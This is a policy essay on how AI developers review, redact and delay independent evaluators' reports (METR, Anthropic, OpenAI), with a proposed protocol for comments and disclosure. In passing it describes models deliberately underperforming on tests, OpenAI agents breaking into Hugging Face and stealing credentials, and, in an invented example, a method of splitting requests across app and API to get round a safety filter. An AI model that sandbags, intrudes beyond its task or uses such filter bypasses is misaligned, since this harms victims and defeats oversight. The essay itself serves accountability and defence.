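Nearly everything known about these redactions comes from METR, which wrote the drafts, agreed to the changes, decided which were important, and told the public. METR has been unusually open, and its footnote about the OpenAI investigation shows that it will disclose things that reflect badly on its own work. But it depends on OpenAI and Anthropic for access, so it has some reason to describe its dealings with them favorably.

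The cases are also a skewed sample, because they all involve one evaluator and two developers and leave out any report that a company blocked. The low number of serious edits before August 2026 may therefore make prior review look less harmful than it is.

White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Irish business, wrote to a British parliamentary committee on December 4, 2026 that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions about its research speed. White confirmed that Anthropic had removed commercially sensitive information from the report and refused to give the committee the unredacted version. White also conceded that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

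The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day. Byrne (2026) accepted that Anthropic might have good reason to keep the material from the public, but argued that this did not justify withholding it from a committee that would treat it as confidential. He asked for a copy by December 11. If Anthropic agrees, people who work for neither the developer nor the evaluator can compare the two versions and judge how much the redactions matter.

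## Does evidence about governments hold for AI companies?

IMF economists and AI evaluators both need the goodwill of the party they assess, so the evidence about governments is a reasonable guide to why evaluators soften their findings. A review right can probably do more harm in AI than this evidence suggests, because a developer can refuse access altogether, often only the developer and the evaluator have the original draft, and AI changes much faster than a country's economy. But developers also have a better reason than most governments to want to see a report first, because an AI report is more likely than an economic one to contain something dangerous.

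### How companies differ from states

A country accepts regular reviews when it joins the IMF, whereas an AI developer can stop admitting evaluators at any time. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has compared evaluators who work inside AI companies to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. Government testers can also lack guaranteed access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relays reports from September that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined.

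Any right to review an evaluation before publication does more harm when the developer can choose whether to give the evaluator access. Nearly half of the IMF mission chiefs surveyed said the need for good relations had made them less candid, even though membership obliges governments to take part in the IMF's reviews. An AI evaluator who could lose access altogether has more reason to give way to the developer.

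An IMF economist who wants to resist a finance minister also has more help than a METR evaluator who wants to resist a developer. A separate IMF department has to approve each change, and the Executive Board already has the original. METR lists 25 technical staff on its website, and it will need the same developer's cooperation again. Under its secrecy rules, few of the evaluator's colleagues could compare a draft with the published text. Prior review is more harmful without internal checks like the IMF's.

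A small nonprofit like METR does have some advantages over the IMF. The IMF depends on its largest members for funding, whereas METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. METR can also turn down an evaluation if the terms are bad. But a developer that dislikes METR can use another evaluator, while a country has no alternative to the IMF. Anthropic, for example, also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and is talking to several other evaluators. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement, partly to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

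AI developers' secrets can also stay sensitive for longer than governments' secrets. A government's plan to devalue its currency stops being secret on the day of the devaluation, but a method for training a model could stay valuable for years, and instructions for making a weapon may never become safe to publish. Developers therefore have a stronger case than governments for removing some material. But removing it can also weaken the report more. An economist can usually leave out a devaluation plan and still explain why a country borrows too much. When METR studied the speed of Anthropic's research, most of its best evidence was secret.

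Anthropic also justified its cuts much more vaguely than the IMF would accept, since IMF staff have to match each deletion to a permitted ground. According to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026), the British committee first asked Anthropic to hand over the full report or justify each cut. White gave a single reason for all the cuts, that the information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers.

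FATF can refer a dispute to its Plenary, where the other governments know the subject and will face evaluations themselves. Rival AI companies also know the subject, but they would learn each other's secrets from an unredacted draft and could win customers if a competitor got a bad result. AI therefore has no natural equivalent of the Plenary, and a dispute usually stays between the developer and the evaluator. This makes prior review more harmful in AI, although governments aren't ideal judges of each other either, since they tend to go easier on their friends.

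Competition could also reduce the harm. If customers could see that three companies had accepted an assessment and a fourth had dropped out, the fourth might lose business. Customers would not have seen this in METR's 2026 pilot, because companies could leave silently. METR also tried not to invite comparisons of the companies' capabilities or safety.

A redaction that stops a rival from copying a training method may also stop it from copying a safeguard. Cotra points out that companies find it legally and socially difficult to share details with competitors in private, so they learn about each other's work mainly from what is public.

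### Errors, hazards and access

Supporters of prior review can accept all these differences and still argue that it gives the public better reports. Developers can catch mistakes in how an evaluator set up a model, and a wrong number is hard to take back once newspapers have printed it.

An accuracy check is enough for that, and technical criticism can also be documented publicly. When OpenAI launched its gpt-oss models, it asked outside assessors to review its method for estimating the worst that someone could do with the models after retraining them for harm. OpenAI changed the method in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. An evaluator could do the same with a developer's comments on a draft.

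A stronger argument for review is that a report on a model's skill at biology or hacking might include a detail that helps an attacker, without the evaluator realising. The developer may know, for instance, that a trick the evaluator describes as fixed still works on another product. In such cases, someone at the company should read the report before publication.

A narrow redaction right would deal with most hazards, but the developer judges what counts as a hazard and may also have commercial reasons to redact, as Anthropic did when it redacted the evidence about its research speed. Such redactions can still be reasonable, and METR (2025) found those in Anthropic's first sabotage report justified on balance.

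The last argument is that developers grant deeper access because they can check what evaluators will publish. For example, OpenAI has let some evaluators read models' raw reasoning, which can reveal that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test. A company's lawyers might never agree to this if the evaluator could publish anything it saw.

But recent experience doesn't suggest that developers will grant deep access only in return for a veto. METR wrote that its 2026 pilot gave it more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than earlier work had. In October, Anthropic widened METR's access further without keeping a veto over its risk analysis, as 春夏冬 reported. These are only two cases, and both came at a time when AI companies wanted to look open to scrutiny. A company that expected a damning report might still insist on a veto.

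### Softening and borrowed credibility

METR has acknowledged that its need for good relationships affected the pilot. It set a fairly high bar for resisting redactions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. A careful author would cut a weak claim anyway, so this may have improved the report. But if METR was less strict with weak claims that flattered the companies, the report would lean in their favour even if every sentence was sound. METR doesn't say whether it applied the same test to unflattering claims and flattering ones.

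Evaluators don't always soften their findings, as METR's harsher reviews of Anthropic show, and ending prior review wouldn't stop all softening. But prior review probably makes it worse, because developers can ask for changes to particular sentences, and evaluators want to stay on good terms with them.

Critics also worry that developers use an evaluator's credibility to bolster their own. A company can tell customers and legislators that a respected outsider has examined its models, and few of them will read the terms of the evaluation. Gyges thinks that presenting METR as a meaningful check looks like an attempt to evade oversight. He cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. He argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

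Anthropic agrees that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is difficult for METR's staff at Anthropic, who use hardware and office space that the company provides. This arrangement helps protect secrets, but it also lets Anthropic end the work by taking back its laptops.

METR's best answer is that it discloses its terms and warns readers about their limits, so nobody who reads the report should think it more independent than it was. Cotra adds that if evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can judge how well they did, and companies will find it harder to get away with using overly friendly evaluators. But this protection is weakest when the developer removes most of the evidence, because readers then have to rely on the evaluator's reputation, which is what the critics are worried about.

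### Illustration: developers block half of the adverse reports

Suppose, using invented numbers, that evaluators finish 100 evaluations and 30 are adverse, meaning they reach a conclusion the developer would rather not make public. Developers block 15 of the 30 and allow the rest to be published. Readers see 85 reports, 15 of them adverse, so they think the adverse rate is 18% when it is 30%. Anyone who compared each published report with its draft would find nothing wrong.

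Now suppose there is also a public list of the 100 evaluations that evaluators began. Readers can see that 15 reports are missing, so the true rate is somewhere between 15 in 100, if none of those was adverse, and 30 in 100, if all of them were. They then know that 18% could be far too low, and a reader who suspects that companies mostly block bad news will guess close to 30%. Without the list, readers couldn't tell how many reports were missing.

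The list can't correct for softening. The last row of the table assumes that developers persuade evaluators to tone down 15 adverse reports instead of blocking them:

| What developers do | Reports published | Adverse reports among them | What readers learn from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 30 (30%) | No reports are missing |
| Block 15 adverse reports | 85 | 15 (18%) | 15 reports are missing, so the true rate is between 15% and 30% |
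| Get 15 adverse reports softened until they no longer count as adverse | 100 | 15 (15%) | No reports are missing, which is falsely reassuring |

Readers are worse off with softened reports than with blocked ones, because the apparent rate is lower and readers have no sign that anything is wrong. If a list made blocking embarrassing, some developers might put more effort into softening. Softening would still be harder than blocking, because developers would need the evaluator's cooperation.

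Somebody would also have to add each evaluation to the list before its results are known, or the adverse ones might never appear. Some reports will be missing for innocent reasons, such as a broken test or an evaluator that ran out of money, and readers who assumed the worst about those would be unfair to the developer. The list also wouldn't show the refusals reported in the UK, because no evaluation begins if a developer never hands over its model.

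### Illustration: a two-month delay

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, give METR's estimate that AI's time horizon, here the length of task that a model completes half the time, doubles about every 3.6 months. To find the growth during a delay, divide the delay in months by 3.6 and raise 2 to that power:

| Publication lag | Length of task that newer models can complete, compared with those at the start |
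|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.05 times as long |
| 1 month | 1.2 times |
| 2 months | 1.5 times |
| 3.6 months | 2 times |
| 12 months | 10 times |

Suppose an evaluator finds that the best available model can complete 20-hour tasks, and that its developer's safeguards are good enough for work of that length. If comments delay the report by two months, the best models will by then complete tasks of about 29 hours. The report may still be right about the model tested, but a reader who takes it as a guide to AI in general will be reassured by a finding that doesn't cover the longer tasks newer models can complete.

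By contrast, an economy that grows by 3% a year is only about 0.5% larger after two months. A late IMF report still describes much the same country, and another usually follows within a year or so, but an AI evaluator may never evaluate the same model again. In August 2026, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a report describing the situation a month earlier would have seemed fine the year before, but now seemed rather old.

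Some findings last longer. A two-month-old result may be nearly as useful as a fresh one if people are still using the model that the evaluator tested. Brundage and colleagues count a company's governance and safety culture among the things that change slowly, and a flaw in a widely used test stays relevant for as long as people use the test. Delay also does little harm if the comment period ends before the model is released and nobody is using it inside the company. Delay does the most harm when the finding is a warning about a model already in use, because people keep relying on the model while the evaluator and the developer argue about wording.

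The factor of 1.5 is also imprecise, because it comes mainly from tasks with answers that a computer can check, and AI is weaker at work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI is improving more slowly in real work. In his comparison, at a success rate of 80%, the task lengths extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data. If the true doubling time were twice METR's figure, the factor for a two-month delay would be 1.2.

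The same multiple of task length can also reflect different increases in difficulty, depending on the starting length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside the range of about 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each multiple. Today's best models are well past that range, so this is a smaller problem for current comparisons than for older ones.

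### Should evaluators refuse the bargain?

An evaluator that refused all review rights could still test public models and publish whatever it found. Most outside assessments already work this way. Brundage and colleagues call them valuable but insufficient, because public information rarely shows exactly how a company tested its model or whether the results would hold elsewhere. The evaluator would lose access to early versions, models without safeguards, raw reasoning and conversations with staff. It also could not test models that a company used only internally, where a dangerous model would probably appear first.

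It would also lose the chance to change things privately. A developer might block a report and still repair the fault it describes, which would make people safer even if they never heard about it. This is a real benefit of accepting a veto, but the public can't know how often it happens, since a developer could also block the report and leave the fault in place.

An evaluator can't gain much by refusing a clause alone, because the developer can hire a less demanding one. If several respected evaluators refused the same clause, the developer would have a harder choice, because it wants a report from an organisation that people trust, and a friendly but unknown evaluator can't provide one. Public promises have also made it more awkward for developers to walk away from evaluators. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent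 outside auditors or evaluators. But a developer can keep that promise and still avoid any particular evaluator.

Evaluators therefore have more bargaining power than their size suggests, and they would do best to use it to resist giving developers the right to approve publication. If a developer can already correct errors and remove dangerous details, a veto does little more to protect its secrets, but it could keep the whole report from readers.

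A legal duty to grant access would change the bargain much more. If the law required a developer to let a qualified evaluator test each new model, the developer could no longer demand a veto in exchange for access. The evaluator could reject a bad edit without losing the next evaluation, as GAO can with a federal agency. Developers would still have good reasons to ask for corrections and redactions, but they would have to persuade the evaluator that each one was justified.

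Much would depend on who chose the evaluator. If developers could pick from a list of approved firms, each firm would still have a reason to be lenient so that it would be picked again. Having a regulator assign evaluators would remove most of that pressure. The law would also have to cover answering evaluators' questions, because a developer could hand over the model and then respond slowly or not at all. A developer that could no longer influence the report's text might also become more careful about what it told evaluators, as some governments have been with the IMF.

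National laws also have limits. A law requiring AI companies to give American evaluators access would not help British ones, and Ruberry reports fears in the UK that only the US government will get to review frontier AI.

A right to test a model also doesn't include a right to publish the results. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and sometimes a regulator, and a summary or redacted version to the public. Byrne asked Anthropic for something similar on behalf of his committee. A regulator with the full report could notice when redactions removed more than secrets, as the IMF's Executive Board does for economic reports.

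## How should a protocol for developer comments work?

A workable protocol would let a developer correct facts, protect real secrets and publish a reply. The evaluator would keep control of the conclusions and publish on a date both sides had agreed on before testing began. Researchers and evaluators have already proposed rules for much of this. They have said less about deadlines and how to settle disputes, where a developer has the most to gain by stalling.

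### The published proposals

Brundage and colleagues make the fullest proposal. They would let the developer correct errors in the draft, supply evidence the auditor had missed, and respond to preliminary conclusions. The auditor would document these responses and, where appropriate, include them in the final record so that readers could see how the auditor had dealt with them. An arbitrator could settle any remaining disagreements about findings or redactions. The developer could also publish a summary instead of the full report, as long as the auditor attested that the summary was fair. But the developer would then choose what to emphasise, and the auditor would have to decide whether a slightly flattering summary was still fair enough to attest to.

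SecureBio, which tests what AI models can do in biology, already follows stricter rules, which build on AEF-1, a standard it helped write as a member of the AI Evaluator Forum. Developers see SecureBio's reports before publication and can point out confidential business information for removal. They can't have a result removed because it is unfavourable, and SecureBio tells readers whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. SecureBio doesn't say how long developers have to respond, or who decides when the two disagree about what is confidential.

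In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR proposed that independent researchers lead investigations of serious incidents or at least review them in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A developer could therefore still write the main report if outsiders were able to check it. To do so, they would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, but thought a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner. Releasing the basic facts first is a good approach because a long argument over the causes of an incident needn't delay an account of what happened.

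Staufer and colleagues propose audit cards, a format for evaluation reports that developers could also use for their own reports. The format sets no rules on what a developer may change. A card lists who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access they had, who chose and paid them, and whether anyone independent reviewed the work. It also includes how to request a correction and what would make the results obsolete, such as a large amount of further training. Staufer and colleagues accept redactions as a simple way to protect sensitive entries.

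*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that outsiders check whether a company follows its own safety framework, and treats what to disclose publicly as a separate question. An accuracy check would be especially useful here because many of the findings would concern records. If a reviewer reports that a company skipped a test it had promised, and the company produces the dated results, the reviewer should change the finding. The company would have a weak case for calling a missed test a trade secret when its promise to run the test was public.

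### Before testing starts

The developer and the evaluator should publish a one-page statement of their terms on the first day of the evaluation. It should list who sees the draft, what they can remove, who settles disputes, who pays, and when the report is due. Publishing the whole contract could reveal prices and security arrangements that outsiders don't need. METR describes the terms in its final report, but readers would learn nothing if the report never appeared. The contract has to allow the parties to publish the statement, and OpenAI's general confidentiality clause does not.

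The evaluator should also register its plan. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for planning and reporting AI evaluations, requires this, along with a justification for any later departure from the plan. The requirement is meant to expose questionable practices such as selective reporting, but registration would also make it harder for a developer to get a test dropped quietly. Evaluators should be able to add dated amendments, since they often discover what matters only after they start.

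The most useful thing for an evaluator to register in advance is which result would count as bad. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for developers' own reports on chemical and biological tests. Its criteria include whether a report states what would have falsified its conclusions, and whether the developer registered this in advance. Outside evaluators could do the same. If an evaluator commits in advance to calling a safeguard inadequate when more than 10% of attacks succeed, there is much less to bargain over if 40% succeed. Some judgements can't be reduced to a threshold, and an evaluator shouldn't invent one just to have something to register.

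### The draft and the deadline

One week is enough for comments on a short report, and two weeks for a long one. METR gave four companies a week's notice of its 2026 pilot report, and OpenAI returned its comments on each draft of the Hugging Face investigation within five days. Air accident investigators allow 60 days, which would be far too long for AI. The comment period should start when the evaluator sends the draft, so that the developer can't gain time by being slow to open it.

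For a large evaluation, the evaluator could send the results first and the conclusions later, as US government auditors do. The developer could then check the numbers while the evaluator was still writing.

Only the evaluator should be able to extend the deadline, and it should announce the new date and the reason. Extensions are sometimes worthwhile, as the extra transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation showed. But if a developer could get more time just by producing new material, it would have a reason to hold some back. If late evidence changes little, the evaluator can put it in an update.

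A draft can reveal the evaluator's secrets. SecureBio keeps some of its test questions private and reports results as summary statistics, so that developers can't improve a model's score on particular tasks. But a developer that can't see any failed answers will have trouble finding errors in the scoring. One compromise is to show the developer a random sample of those answers and then stop using the questions they came from.

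### Who decides what

The developer should have to label each comment and support it with evidence. The label determines who decides:

| Comment | What the developer supplies | Who decides | If they still disagree at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error or missing context | Logs, documents or a repeat of the test | Evaluator | The text stands, and the developer can object in its reply |
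| Unrepaired security flaw | An account of how attackers could use the passage, and a repair date | Evaluator, with appeal to an arbiter | The details stay out until a set date |
| Dangerous knowledge | The passage and the harm it could enable | An independent expert | The details stay out |
| Trade secret | Why competitors don't know it, and what they would gain | Arbiter | The passage stays out, and a note marks it as disputed |
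| Different interpretation | Its argument | Evaluator | The text stands, and the argument goes in the reply |

The table has no row for requests for a gentler tone because the evaluator shouldn't consider them. If a harsh word makes a sentence inaccurate, the developer can call it a factual error and show why.

It is probably best to give the final say on what counts as a secret to an arbiter whom both sides choose at the start, before they know what they will disagree about. The developer could use that power to hide embarrassing findings, the evaluator may not know what a competitor could do with a technical detail, and a joint panel could deadlock. Both sides should share the cost of the arbiter, whoever wins.

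Disputed secrets should stay out of the report until the arbiter rules, because nobody can undo their publication. The rest of the report should still appear on time. The developer might then call everything a secret to keep it out of the report on the day newspapers cover it. To discourage this, the arbiter could publish how many of each developer's claims it rejected, and refuse temporary protection to any developer that repeatedly makes bad claims.

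### Changes, replies and redactions

METR has published two versions of some reviews side by side, which is the most open way to show changes. But drafts often contain secrets, so a log of changes will usually be more practical. Each entry would give the type of comment, what the evaluator did, and whether the change made the developer look better or worse. The log should also include rejected requests, because they show how much pressure the evaluator was under, and edits to emphasis and tone, like those in the Hugging Face report.

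The developer's reply should have a word limit and appear with the report. It should reach the evaluator a day or two before publication, so that the evaluator can check it for private test questions or people's names. The evaluator could add a short answer, but further replies would delay the report. To keep its findings from being taken out of context, SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's where public disclosure is appropriate.

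A redaction statement can be a single sentence. In its 2026 pilot, METR said that nothing the companies had redacted was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it. A list would be better, stating for each cut what kind of information was removed, who asked for the removal, and whether the information would have made the conclusion look stronger or weaker. Some cuts will be hard to describe without revealing the secret, and the evaluator can say so.

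METR also tries to mark each place where a conclusion depends on non-public evidence. This is useful even if nobody has redacted anything, because it shows readers which conclusions they can't check. OpenAI recommends that, subject to security and confidentiality concerns, reports describe the claim under test, the system, the budget, the methods for drawing out the model's abilities, and the checks for misleading results. The evaluator should always treat these details as important, because readers can't interpret a score without all of them. If any are redacted, the evaluator should say this in the redaction statement.

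The original contract should give the evaluator permission to publish once the deadline passes, so that the developer couldn't block publication by not responding. If the developer cut off access partway through the evaluation, the evaluator could publish what it had found and say when access ended. For the most rigorous audits, Brundage and colleagues think auditors should go further and draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as auditors do in other fields.

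### Flaws, hazards and trade secrets

An evaluator that finds a security flaw should tell the developer the same day. The developer can then work on a fix while the evaluator finishes its tests and writes the draft. If the flaw hasn't been fixed by publication, the report can say how serious it is and leave out how to exploit it. OpenAI's account of a test by the UK's AI Security Institute does this. It says that testers found a single attack pattern that got GPT-5.5 to produce forbidden cybersecurity content across all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied, but it doesn't describe the pattern.

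The method should be published on a fixed later date, such as six weeks after the developer learns of the flaw, which is close to the limit in the EU's Code of Practice. Some flaws will take longer to fix because the model must be retrained, so the arbiter should be able to postpone the date. The protocol also has to specify who warns other companies. At a workshop summarised by Stanford HAI, Carlini said it isn't clear whom to tell about a flaw in a model that other companies use in their products, since the flaw affects them too. The developer may be reluctant to alarm its customers, so the evaluator should be allowed to warn them if the developer doesn't.

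Findings about biological and cyber hazards need a different rule because some never become safe to publish. Government testers haven't settled how much to reveal. UK AISI, the British testing body, notes a tension between openness about methods and the risk that others will reproduce a dangerous ability. But evaluators can reveal a good deal about a test without explaining how to do harm. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, explains why evaluators should state which risks they are testing for and what sort of user the test represents. For example, they can say that a test simulated an amateur with a month to spare without publishing any of the model's answers.

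SecureBio decides what is hazardous by checking a reference list called the BioTIER refusal set or by consulting people from universities, civil society and governments. The developer can raise a concern but doesn't decide what counts as hazardous. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving any details left out of the report to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and including that body's statement in the report. The deadline should never force anyone to publish a passage that an independent expert considers dangerous.

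Trade secrets are hardest to handle when they contain the main evidence, as in METR's study of Anthropic's research speed. The evaluator should first try to make the evidence less precise. A range can replace an exact figure, or "a small share of the training data" can replace the recipe. If that would still reveal too much, a second expert could read the full evidence and make an estimate before seeing the evaluator's. Suppose the evaluator thinks research has become twice as fast and the second expert thinks it has become 1.5 times as fast. Readers of both estimates would learn that the hidden evidence is ambiguous without seeing it. Brundage and colleagues likewise suggest measuring the quality of audits by whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

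If the developer won't allow a second reader either, the evaluator should say at the top of the report that the public is relying on its word.

### Unreleased models and urgent dangers

A report on an unreleased model can usually wait until the release, but it needs a publication deadline in case the developer never releases the model. Otherwise a developer could keep a worrying report private for as long as it used the model only internally. Ninety days after the draft would be reasonable. If the model was still secret then, the evaluator could publish without naming it or describing its commercial features. Once the model is out, the evaluator should also be free to publish results from the version without safeguards.

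Registration is awkward for these models because even the timing of an evaluation can be secret, as METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains. A neutral registrar could keep the entry secret until the final date and then publish it. The public would then learn that the evaluation had taken place, even if the developer had blocked the report.

An evaluator shouldn't wait for comments if people outside the company are in immediate danger. During the Hugging Face incident, at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and when OpenAI discovered that its own models were responsible. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then, and OpenAI later said that the agents had also compromised credentials on four other platforms. If an outside evaluator had noticed the agents' activity first, waiting a week for OpenAI to comment on a draft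 would have left those platforms exposed.

The contract should let the evaluator warn the victims and a named public authority within a day, and tell the developer at the same time. This should apply only when serious harm is happening or about to happen and a warning could reduce it. Two senior people at the evaluator should have to agree to the warning, because a false alarm could do real damage. The warning needs only the facts that help people protect themselves, and the full report can follow the normal timetable.

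### Who should see the full text?

Someone other than the developer and the evaluator should be able to read the unredacted report. METR read the unredacted version of Anthropic's first sabotage report and checked that the public version marked the redactions accurately. When METR writes the report itself, someone else has to do this.

A regulator is a good choice because it can act on what it reads, for example by ordering a repair without revealing the flaw. But a government may have its own reasons to keep a report secret, especially if its army uses the model. A rival evaluator would understand the evidence better, though it might want the developer as a client. Brundage and colleagues propose a private oversight body for AI auditors, with standards approved by the government, modelled on the board the United States created for company auditors after Enron's accounting scandal. Such a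 body could rule on redactions, repeat some audits and take away an auditor's credentials. Setting it up could take years, so a small panel of experts on fixed terms is more realistic for now.

Whoever reads the unredacted text should publish a short statement saying whether the redactions removed only what the developer claimed, and whether the public version fairly represents the whole. They shouldn't need the developer's approval to publish it, since that would recreate the same problem.

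### An invented example

Suppose an evaluator tests a model that is already on sale. It registers in advance that it will call the model's safety filter inadequate if more than 10% of its attacks succeed. Its draft contains this finding:

> We asked the model for help with 150 cyberattack tasks, using a method that gets around its safety filter, and it gave usable help with 63. We began each request in the phone app and finished it through the programming interface, because the filter checks the two halves separately. The developer trained the filter on 2 million refused requests that an older model had reworded, and only 1% of them were about hacking. The filter fails easily and is inadequate for a model that anyone can use.

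The developer sends five comments:

| Comment | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Wrong number: logs show that the filter was switched off during 6 of the 63 successful attacks. | Accepted. The evaluator removes the 6 from both totals, leaving 57 of 144. It also checks the 87 failed attacks for the same fault and finds none. |
| Unpatched flaw: the second sentence tells attackers what to do. | Accepted for now. The evaluator withholds the method until six weeks after it reported the flaw. |
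| Trade secret: competitors could copy the way the developer made its training data. | Partly accepted. The arbiter removes the amount and source of the data, but keeps the fact that little of it concerned hacking. |
| Disputed interpretation: the filter is adequate because the developer would ban attackers before they got far. | Rejected, since the registered threshold was for the filter alone. The evaluator adds that it did not test bans, and the developer makes its argument in the reply. |
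| Gentler wording: replace "fails easily" with "could be more robust in some settings". | Rejected without going to the arbiter, because the developer offers no evidence that the phrase is wrong. |

The published finding reads:

> We asked the model to help with 144 cyberattack tasks, using a method that gets around its safety filter, and it gave usable help with 57. [We are withholding the method until March 30 while the developer repairs a flaw.] Very little of the filter's training data concerned hacking. [We redacted the amount and source of the data at the developer's request.] The filter fails easily and is inadequate for a model that anyone can use. We did not test whether the developer would ban an attacker first.

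According to the redaction statement, the amount and source of the data don't matter to the conclusion, readers need the withheld method to repeat the test, and the arbiter has read that method. The correction recorded in the log lowered the success rate from 42% to 40%, which is still far above the threshold.

| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| February 1 | The two sides publish their terms, name the arbiter and register the evaluation. |
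| February 16 | The evaluator finds the flaw and reports it to the developer the same day. |
| March 1 | The evaluator sends the draft to the developer. |
| March 8 | Comments are due. |
| March 10 | The evaluator and the arbiter finish their rulings, and the developer receives the final text. |
| March 12 | The developer's reply is due. |
| March 15 | The evaluator publishes the report, the reply, the log and the redaction statement. |
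| March 30 | The evaluator publishes the method, unless the arbiter has allowed more time. |

If the developer had sent nothing by March 8, the evaluator would still have published on March 15. It would have withheld the method anyway, but it would have published the wrong number and the trade secret. The developer therefore has a strong reason to answer on time.

### Signs that a protocol is failing

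One report can't show whether a protocol works. After ten or twenty, some patterns should cause concern, although most of them could also have innocent causes:

| Warning sign | Possible innocent cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all corrections help the developer | Faulty test set-ups often make models or safeguards look worse | Have a second evaluator look for errors in the other direction |
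| Developers rarely comment, and reports are mild | The models have become safer | Survey the evaluator's staff anonymously about what they left out |
| Redactions increasingly hide important evidence | Evaluators are using more internal data | Ask the trusted reader to compare a sample with the originals |
| Extensions become routine | Evaluations have grown longer | Count the days of delay that each side caused |
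| Registered evaluations end without a report | Tests broke or money ran out | Require a published reason for each |
| Each contract covers less than the last | Earlier work answered some questions | Compare the registered questions over several years |
| Harsh evaluators don't get invited back | Another evaluator had better expertise | List who tested each major release |

The last two signs are the most serious because they involve decisions the developer makes before a draft exists, when rules on comments have no effect.

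### Objections from both sides

Developers may argue that every extra reader could leak their secrets, and the risk is real. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and had later probed its public-facing systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. A protocol can reduce the risk by showing the arbiter only the disputed passages, on the developer's own computers if necessary. Some risk will remain, but a developer already accepts some when it agrees to any outside evaluation.

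A company may also object that a week is too short for its engineers, lawyers and security staff to read a long report, but it will know the date months ahead and can keep people free. A stronger objection is that the evaluator would be judging its own mistakes. This is fair, and the printed reply is only a partial remedy, because newspapers may repeat the wrong number and ignore the reply. The arbiter could also rule on disputes that can be settled from logs, such as whether a filter was running. SecureBio also promises to publish errata for any errors it finds after publication.

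Evaluators are more likely to worry that no developer will sign. SecureBio's experience is somewhat encouraging. It refuses to let developers hide unfavourable results, and it has still published its own reports on models it tested before release, including GPT-5.5. This doesn't show that developers would accept an arbiter or a fixed deadline. Evaluators would have a better chance of getting both if they asked as a group, perhaps by adding them to AEF-1, so that no single evaluator looked unusually difficult.

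Logging could also push developers to make their requests by phone. The protocol can require evaluators to log calls and have two people on each one, but it would rely on evaluators to comply honestly. The paperwork would also burden a team of three. A small evaluation of a public model probably needs only a rule for reporting flaws, since the draft contains none of the developer's secrets.

Finally, a careful protocol could make a heavily restricted evaluation look more independent than it is. A commenter on METR's Hugging Face report praised the investigators but criticised OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted a neutral body with the access and editorial independence of US crash investigators, by law if necessary. Better rules for comments wouldn't provide that access. Brundage and colleagues propose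 that auditors state in every report what they did not examine and why, including when the company refused access. Evaluators should put this on the first page, next to the conclusions, and developers should not be able to redact it.
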